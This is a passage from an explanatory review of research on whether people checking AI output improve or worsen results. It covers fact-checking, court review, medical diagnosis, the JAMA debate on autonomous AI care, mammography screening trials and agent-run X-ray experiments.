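Xu and colleagues had also found little benefit from routing. They used 1,886 questions, more than 420 crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3% on the 952 questions in the main test, or about four extra right answers. They estimate their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result doesn't show whether the gain was real.

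*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers with an AI that had web search. Both judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the crowd workers was right 80.6% of the time. When the crowd workers decided only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

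The two studies differ in how people did on the questions where the AI was unsure:

| Questions with low AI confidence | AI | People without help |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues (280) | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Xu and colleagues (122) | 37.7% | 28.4% |

Giving people the questions on which the AI had low confidence helped in the first study and would have hurt in the second. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A person can often check a doubtful fact by searching further, but the second study's questions included graduate-level science and difficult puzzles. Specialists might have done much better on those. Low confidence is therefore a reason to give a question to a person only if that person is likely to do better on it than the AI.

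Jain and colleagues may have slightly overestimated the gain, because they used the same sentences to choose the confidence level for routing and to measure accuracy. But a range of other levels also gave some improvement. The answer key was also written by people, which could favour the human raters if they make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of help for the sentences on which the AI was unsure. The only one that clearly improved individual raters' accuracy showed them the AI's search results and short quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict.

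The evidence helped these raters when the AI's own verdict was right. They were right in 79% of those cases, compared with 71% for raters without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, the figures were 64% and 62%, a difference that chance could explain, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right. But it made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments did not noticeably change their accuracy, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

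Routing accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when majority votes from raters with evidence replaced those from raters without it. Practice may explain some of that rise, since many of the raters with evidence could have taken part in the earlier experiments. In a later round, experienced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made raters worse. Help that suits beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to more skilled people, such as specialists.

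Another remedy is to collect the person's answer separately and combine it with the AI's using a rule, as Zöller and colleagues did for diagnoses. When Shi and colleagues combined Sonnet's answers with those of raters who hadn't seen its list, the result was 67.9%, slightly better than the 67.4% with raters who had seen it.

### Checking court papers

An AI's verdict may do less harm when the checker can easily test it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an AI assistant for a court in Los Angeles (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company suing, but court staff must first check that the papers meet legal requirements, including that the company sued in time.

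The assistant gives a verdict on each requirement and quotes the passages or tables that support it. The user can open the original page with the quotation highlighted. In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Three other annotators had already judged each case independently, and their majority view was the answer key.

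Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate, a 6% relative improvement, and spent 26% less time on each requirement. Checking AI work doesn't always save time, however. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial with 17 eye doctors in Kyoto, found that editing AI drafts gave no clear time saving on discharge summaries and took longer on referral letters.

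Worledge and colleagues also scored the assistant alone. Students using it did better than the assistant by one to three points on six of the seven requirements, and two points worse on the other. The advantage isn't statistically significant. Averaging the published accuracies and converting them into errors gives these approximate results:

| | Average accuracy | Errors in 1,428 decisions |
|---|---|---|
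| Students alone | 88% | 165 |
| Assistant alone | 93% | 104 |
| Students with assistant | 94% | 90 |
| Accepting every case | 94% | 89 |

Accuracy can mislead here, as the last row shows. Most papers met most requirements, so a clerk who approved everything without reading it would be as accurate as the students with the assistant, but would miss all 89 defects. The students found about 67 defects alone and about 75 with the assistant. With the assistant, they also wrongly rejected fewer valid items, about 76 instead of 144. Finding defects matters most to someone facing an unjust debt ruling, but Worledge and colleagues don't report how many the assistant found alone, so we can't tell whether the students improved on it there.

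Students still accepted some of the assistant's mistakes that others working without it had avoided, but they caught most of its errors. The evidence for each decision was in the case papers, which averaged about 55 pages, and the assistant pointed students to the relevant lines. Raters checking facts on the open web had no fixed set of documents. The students also had ten minutes per case, while the court's lawyers average about four, so busy staff might check less carefully.

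### Deciding how much stock to order

The clearest gain over AI alone comes from a business game in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In a classroom experiment, 69 people decided how much of a product to order over several periods. Extra stock cost money to store, and ordering too little lost sales. A standard algorithm recommended an order each time, and in some games a language model adjusted the recommendation and explained why.

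| Who made the decision | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person with the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model with the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person with both | 0.534 |
| Language model with both the algorithm and occasional human guidance | 0.464 |

The score is a standardised measure of profit, so higher is better. People who saw the language model's advice and made the final decision scored 0.052 higher than the model alone. The difference was statistically significant in an analysis Baek and colleagues had planned in advance. No group worked without an algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done alone.

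People helped most when the model got the situation wrong, for example by treating a lost order as if it would still arrive. The game also gave them regular feedback. A player who follows bad advice soon sees empty shelves or unsold stock and can trust the model less next time, whereas a rater judging a deceptive message may never learn that she was wrong. An order is also a quantity, so a player can choose a number between her own estimate and the AI's.

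The gain also depended on how people took part. When they only gave the model general guidance every four periods, the average score was 0.464, no better than the model's score without them. The experiment used three products, so the size of the gain could be quite different elsewhere.

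## Pooled results and the case that expert checking lowers quality

Doctors using GPT-5 on kidney cases did worse than GPT-5 alone, but people in the inventory game did better than their language model alone. A meta-analysis can show which result is more common and what the successful experiments have in common. In August 2026, four authors used such results to argue that doctors who check an AI's work will soon make it worse.

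### The largest meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a value of Hedges' *g*, which is, apart from a small correction for sample size:

*g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

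The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. If it is 10 percentage points, a team that scores 2.3 points below the comparison has a *g* of −0.23. If it is 5 points, the same loss gives a *g* of −0.46. Researchers can therefore use *g* to pool tests with different scales, but a hospital can't tell from it how many more patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

| Average *g* for the team | All 370 effect sizes | AI stronger alone (249) | Human stronger alone (121) |
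|---|---|---|---|
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| Against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| Against the AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Teams also scored 0.30 above AI alone (95% interval −0.03 to 0.62), but that average depends on the experiments where the AI was weaker than the person, so it doesn't show that a person usually improves an AI's work. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered the score.

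In one set of experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better than either people or the AI alone at identifying birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People spotted fake reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, and identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

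### Why the average doesn't settle a particular case

The overall figure of −0.23 depends on which experiments researchers ran. The AI was stronger than the humans in two thirds of the comparisons. If the split had been even, the two subgroup averages would have given an overall figure of about −0.04, or almost no loss.

The results also vary widely. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of settings would show a gain over the better party. That fits the raw results for choices scored by accuracy, where 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) were positive.

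The kind of AI may matter too. The average loss was 0.59 with simple statistical models and 0.02 with deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI. But simple models often make numerical predictions, which people tend to do poorly, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution that the pooled figures come from older studies and may not apply to work with current systems.

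On tasks with open-ended answers, which are closer to writing a hazard list, human-AI teams scored 0.19 above the better of the human or the AI alone. With only 34 effect sizes, that gain could be due to chance. Using experts doesn't clearly prevent losses, since the average loss was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

### Learning when to trust the AI

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to learn how good the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave feedback.

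| | Average *g* against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

An explanation may help people only if they can find out whether explanations of that kind tend to be right. Without feedback, they can't tell a convincing reason for a wrong answer from one for a right answer.

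This idea is plausible but has little support. The bottom row draws on 24 effect sizes from no more than four studies, and its interval includes zero. No study compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for such differences one at a time and found that the effect kept the same direction, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

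They also looked at three studies that published results question by question. People learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. That would reduce the loss from checking, but not enough to beat the AI.

Feedback is also hardest to get in some of the work that most needs checking. An engineer who deletes a real hazard from a list may not find out for years, and may never find out if the hazard doesn't cause an accident.

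### Pooled studies in medicine

Three medical reviews seem to disagree about whether doctors and AI work well together, partly because they make different comparisons.

| Review | Studies | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | clinicians alone | small gain in combined scores, very uncertain |
| Tretow and colleagues | 15 | doctors alone | *g* = 0.20 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 52 | clinicians alone, and the better of the two | AI helps clinicians, but teams rarely beat both |

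Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that help from language models raised scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions by 4.9 percentage points, but only two studies contributed to that figure. Their predicted range for a new setting, from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, is too wide to be much use to a hospital. AI help also improved the quality of medical documents, but around 26% to 36% still had factual errors. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI didn't always do better than AI alone.

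*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise estimate. It combines results from 498 doctors, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.29. The benefit is much smaller than the 0.64 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for the same comparison across all fields. The 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI had helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever of the human or AI did better alone.

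*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the review that does address complementarity. It found that AI improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they answered first, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Both results make sense if the AI was usually more accurate than the clinicians, because clinicians who answer first are harder to persuade and junior clinicians make more errors for the AI to correct.

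### The argument in JAMA

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the US, prefers to call AI "augmented intelligence", because it thinks AI should assist doctors. In the AMA's own journal, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla (2026) rejected that view in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. They argue as follows:

1. AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
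2. Its lead will probably grow, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose their skills.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. Putting a doctor in the loop to correct the AI is therefore likely to make its work worse.

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports a prediction that AI will be ready to work without a doctor in some areas of care, perhaps many, by 2030. The prediction excludes radiology, because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists. Surgery and other physical procedures will also still need people.

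Some of the authors stand to profit if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, is a partner at an investment firm with health-care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The AMA also has an interest, since it represents physicians, whose work is at stake.

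### How strong is AI alone?

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, for example, assessors approved of how Google's AMIE system drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 16% of a subset. In a 2023 trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

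These results are good evidence that AI beats unaided doctors at several tasks, at least in simulations. But like the comparisons with MAI-DxO, they don't test whether a doctor could improve the AI's answers.

The evidence that doctors are losing skill is weaker. One study found that after some clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths that can lead to cancer in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. As Margondai and colleagues point out, the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after the introduction of AI differed, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly. If the loss of skill is real, it is also a problem for the proposal in JAMA, because doctors who no longer made these decisions would presumably lose the skill faster and be less able to take over if the AI failed.

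Emanuel and colleagues also treat old evidence inconsistently. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, reasonably objecting that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But they rely on the 106 experiments, all published by June 2023, to show that human checking does harm. They could reply that AI changes faster than people's habits of checking it, though the results on feedback suggest that those habits depend partly on how people work with the AI.

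### Does a weaker checker always do harm?

The argument depends most on the claim that people make a better AI worse. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes the article's prediction that "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care". The meta-analysis supports this as a tendency, since the average loss was 0.54 where the AI was stronger. It doesn't support a general rule, and two experiments in the same collection contradict one:

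| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists told an AI which features of a patient to consider, and the AI made the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| An AI classified some images and passed others to a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |

In both cases, the AI did better than the person, and the two together did better than the AI alone. The fact-checking experiment, in which crowd workers decided only the sentences the AI was unsure about, had the same result. In all three, people contributed but could not overrule the AI whenever they liked.

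People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Their results are therefore good evidence against giving a weaker judge an unlimited veto, but much weaker evidence about other ways of using that judge's knowledge. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. In one of these, people edited an AI's summaries, and people working alone wrote better ones.

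Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess. No unaided person has beaten an unaided computer since 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. If teams were still ahead for part of that period, a weaker human partner remained useful for some years after computers became the better players, so chess supports the forecast but not the rule. Chess also differs from medicine because the computer has complete information about the board.

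To explain why doctors would do harm, Emanuel and colleagues cite *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that the computer is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among experts. In the kidney trial, doctors often kept a wrong answer after seeing GPT-5's right one, which is consistent with this explanation.

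Other critics of human oversight have the opposite worry, that time pressure and automation bias often reduce it to quick approvals. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*. A doctor who approves everything makes the AI neither less accurate nor safer. The more common failure probably varies by workplace, and a hospital would need to know which it has before trying to fix it.

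### What the doctor knows and the AI doesn't

Most of the trials behind the argument used written cases, so they don't show how much a doctor could help by having information the AI lacks.

Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis for 850 of 1,000 patients. In 30 of its 150 errors, the doctor knows a decisive fact that isn't in the record, such as a symptom the patient mentioned on the way out. If she corrects those 30 and accepts the AI's other diagnoses, 880 patients get the right diagnosis. But suppose she also overrules the AI in 60 other cases because she reads the same facts differently, and she corrects 15 errors but replaces 45 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The total then falls by 30, back to 850.

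A trial that gave both of them the same complete summary would measure the loss of 30 but not the gain of 30, so her checking would look harmful when, in practice, it made no difference overall. We don't know the real numbers, and they could easily show a net gain or a net loss from checking.

A comment published with Prasad's reply to the JAMA article adds that someone has usually checked these written cases for errors. Real records contain mistakes that staff copy from one note to the next, and the comment mentions one record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. It also cites an experiment in which leading models repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their outputs.

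These objections are weaker against the AMIE study, where the AI had to question the patients. But those patients were simulated, and real ones may be vague or leave things out. According to *JAMA Paper Says AI Has Surpassed Human Doctors* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT Home, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, cites research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from chatbots.

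Having extra information doesn't necessarily mean the doctor should make the final decision, though. She could tell the AI about the symptom and ask it for a new diagnosis, which might capture the gain of 30 without the loss. This wouldn't work if she realized a fact was important only after seeing a wrong diagnosis. An experiment with doctors and real patients could test both arrangements by comparing the AI's first answer, its answer after the doctor shares what she knows, and the doctor's final decision.

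### Replies from doctors

Whyte also objects that some of the studies cited in JAMA are only simulations and that some contradict its conclusion. Emanuel answers that the article is a prediction about four years from now, when AI will be much better. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but improvements in AI alone are not evidence of how doctors and AI will perform together on real patients.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, the BMJ Digital Health & AI article on the "fundamental theorem", came out three months before the JAMA article. It notes that tests of complex reasoning cover only part of a doctor's work and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI. It calls for studies in working clinics and asks which qualities only human professionals can provide.

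Robert Wachter, whose book on AI in health care predicts that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class", concedes more. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem. He still thinks that Emanuel and colleagues undervalue the work doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will continue to want that work.

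Prasad, an oncologist, thinks it entirely possible that doctors will overrule AI and make outcomes worse. He also doubts that the need for a human touch will protect doctors' jobs as they are now, because a nurse with a good bedside manner could provide much of that touch. If he is right, patients may want a person present without needing that person to check the diagnosis.

### Accountability

Some reasons for keeping a doctor involved don't depend on her improving the diagnosis. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that, however accurate AI becomes, a person must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome. Another obstacle is practical. Taking people out of the decision makes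 it harder to settle who is liable for an AI's mistake, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues note. US payment systems also have no category for care without a clinician.

Vaccaro and colleagues add that people may be worth including even when they lower average accuracy, if they prevent rare but disastrous errors. This is still an argument about accuracy, with serious errors weighted more heavily, so researchers can test it.

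Accountability can also worsen an expert's decisions. In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that having doctors check AI output moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. They describe a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the AI's view, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to justify her decision in writing, and the patient could come to harm if the AI was right. She may order the biopsy to protect herself, even when she is fairly sure the patient doesn't need it.

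Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for useful review. The clinician must understand the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. These conditions are sensible, but a doctor could meet all four and still be wrong more often than right when overruling the AI.

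*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test them. Someone can be accountable for an AI system without approving every answer it gives. For example, a hospital could make a named doctor responsible for choosing the system, checking samples of its work and switching it off if it fails, while limiting when staff may overrule it on individual patients.

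## Observation of systems in use

Records of systems in use can show how experts and AI perform on ordinary patients, provided that someone later finds out who was right.

### Why breast screening is the best-documented case

Breast screening meets that condition better than most expert work. A cancer that a reader misses on a mammogram usually grows until the woman notices a lump or a later screening finds it. A biopsy then confirms it, as with the 454 cancers mentioned earlier. Researchers can then go back to the old image and mark each reader's verdict right or wrong.

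Many breast screening programmes outside the US have two people read every mammogram. If they disagree, or in some programmes if either of them suspects cancer, colleagues discuss the images and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. AI can replace one reader, add a third opinion, or select which images need two readers, without changing the rest of the process.

### The MASAI trial

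MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI within a running screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for 105,915 Swedish women. Two radiologists read the mammograms of half the women in the usual way. The other half went through a triage system:

1. AI software gives each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10.
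2. One radiologist reads the images that score 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they can also see marks on the suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back.

| | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (the medical term for recall) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
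| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings in women whom the readers had cleared. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% rise in these cancers, and it did. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, but the 95% interval runs from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces them.

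The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to interim results reported by the cancer news site ecancer. One reading per woman instead of two would have cut the reading by 50%, so only a small minority of women can have needed a second reader.

The higher sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the group with AI and 262 in the group without it, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. That makes 420 known cancers in one group and 355 in the other, although two random halves of the same population should have about the same number. Some of the missing 65 are probably still undetected in the group without AI. If so, the count of cancers in that group is too low, and its true sensitivity is below 73.8%. Others may be cancers that grow too slowly ever to cause harm, so finding them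 has no benefit. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they started, so harmless cancers probably don't explain the whole difference.

MASAI is good evidence that this combination of radiologists and AI works better than two radiologists. It doesn't show that the radiologists are necessary, because the trial had no AI-only group. If the AI alone would have found 85% of the cancers with the same specificity, the radiologists made its results worse, but the trial's figures would be the same.

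### Images that the AI calls normal

A German study offers a partial answer because it recorded what radiologists found on images that the AI classified as normal. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each examination, radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tags images that the AI classifies as clearly normal. If a radiologist clears an image that the AI rates as highly suspicious, an alert prompts her to reconsider.

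After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with the viewer found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same number of women. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the viewer. Its records also show who added what:

| | Examinations | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tagged the images as normal, but a radiologist was suspicious | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |
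| Radiologist cleared the images, then accepted the AI's alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |

The AI tagged 154,891 examinations as normal in this group. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each, so reading all of them once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read these images. Compared with screening without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, instead of 17.6%, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

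The radiologists might have found more than 20 cancers if they hadn't seen the "normal" tag. In the group without the viewer, where the AI's verdict was hidden, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI would have tagged as normal. At that rate, the radiologists with the viewer would have found 36. The shortfall could be due to automation bias, but it is only just larger than chance would easily explain, and radiologists chose which images to open in the viewer.

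The study supports leaving clearly normal images to the AI, but it provides less evidence about the other 40%. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw, and we don't know how many of the rejected alerts were correct because the study counted only cancers found at screening.

### AI as a third reader

In another German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read mammograms from 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results, so researchers could compare the three readers directly. The software was almost the same as that used in MASAI. Any reader, human or AI, could send a case to a group discussion.

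| Readers | Cancers found | Cases sent for discussion | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110 or 111 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

The AI did better than the average radiologist and about as well as a pair of radiologists. It found ten cancers that both radiologists missed, and it missed 13 that at least one of them found. Together, the three readers found every cancer in the table, but only because the table leaves out any cancer that all three missed. Finding the ten extra cancers required 861 more discussions and calling back 149 more women.

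The results in the AI's row still depend on people. The AI flagged 1,223 cases, and radiologists in the discussions narrowed these to 424 women, including all 102 known to have cancer. The experts clearly improved the AI's output, raising its precision from 8% to 24%. But women they didn't call back returned to routine screening, so any cancers the group wrongly dismissed are missing from the count. The same applies to ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study with a similar design. Radiologists there also discussed the cases that the AI flagged, although the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that AI alone matched two radiologists.

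Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential, because four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a less aggressive type. This difference is a good reason to weight cancers by severity, though four cases is a small number. Eight of the 13 missed cancers scored 9, just below the cut-off, so a lower threshold would also have caught some of them. One revised rule would have found 107 cancers instead of 102, but sent 1,759 cases for discussion instead of 1,223.

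### Google's system in the NHS

In a study from Britain's National Health Service, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared AI alone with human readers. They ran Google's AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women and used cancers found over the following 39 months as the reference standard: 876 found at the original screening, 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next screening.

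The AI found 54% of these cancers and the first human reader found 44%. The AI also found 54% of the invasive cancers, compared with 46% for the final decision after two readings and any arbitration. The AI's sensitivity would have been 91% if the key had contained only the cancers found at the original screening.

Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the first reader. Kelly and colleagues call the AI's specificity "noninferior" because they had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to five percentage points. Among 114,000 healthy women, a five-point difference would mean about 5,700 extra false alarms, while the actual difference of 0.9 points means about 1,000.

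The AI also got credit for some cancers that it may have flagged partly by luck. It flagged about a quarter of the women whose cancer appeared later. Among those it flagged, it marked the exact location in only 58% of the women with interval cancers and 53% of those whose cancers were found at the next screening. If doctors had called back the other flagged women, they might have examined the wrong spot and found nothing.

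Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. The human reader and AI together found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though arbitrators had 60% more cases to settle. The pairing found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 9.3 for the AI alone. This suggests that the human reader improved detection, but the figures come from separate analyses and don't account for false alarms.

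In a trial run at 12 London sites, people were then needed for a different reason, to correct the AI's threshold. The AI read 9,266 new cases in 2023, but nobody acted on its verdicts. The researchers had set its threshold using images from 2016. Within about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

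The AI still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, but its scores had shifted, so the old cut-off no longer suited them. Newer equipment may be part of the reason. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Someone who watches the weekly totals is more likely to notice such a shift than someone who checks one image at a time. But the totals varied a lot from week to week, so a smaller shift would have been hard to detect.

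### Which cancers each misses

If people and AI reliably missed different kinds of cancer, a screening programme could decide in advance which to trust for each kind. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and the 11 that human readers missed had a median size of 21 mm.

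People may have missed some of the larger cancers through lapses of attention, which a second radiologist might also catch. Fourteen radiologists who looked at the images again tended to find the cancers people had missed more suspicious than those the AI had missed, though that difference could be due to chance. A cancer counted as missed by people even if only one of several readers had cleared it.

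Lehnen and colleagues found a different pattern with other software. Of 39 cancers no larger than about 10 mm, the AI found 36 and the average radiologist found 28. Cancer size is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the AI or the radiologist is right, at least not across different AI systems.

### How second readers treat the AI's marks

In most of these studies, the radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's verdict, or the researchers only simulated how radiologists and AI would work together. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested AI-first review directly in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists each checked old mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see a first reader's marks, which came at random from the AI or from one of five other radiologists, and could accept them, dismiss them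 or add their own.

| First reader | Accuracy before checking | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% |

Checking raised the AI's accuracy by about seven points to 80.8%, mostly by removing false alarms. (The paper's abstract gives 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy, but the detailed results show that it is the accuracy after checking.) The checked results were still less accurate than those of the first radiologists working alone, so this wasn't complementarity.

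The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. The odds that they corrected a first reader's mistake were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The full table of results contains only 13 such dismissals in total, so if both counts are right, the second readers never dismissed a cancer that a colleague had marked. Across all the readings, they caught 20 cancers that the first reader had missed, and the 13 dismissals offset most of that gain.

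Radiologists may behave differently in real screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. When the results are adjusted to a normal population, the second readers would have called back about one woman in five, several times the rate in the German and British programmes.

### AI agents running X-ray experiments

Researchers can also use records to find out who catches mistakes when AI does most of the work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents run experiments at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. A lead agent assigned work to others that operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. One scientist set the goals and could step in at any time. An AI auditor later read the complete transcripts and identified who had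 introduced each error and who had noticed it first.

| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that someone caught | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Caught by an AI agent | 70 | 148 | 117 |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |

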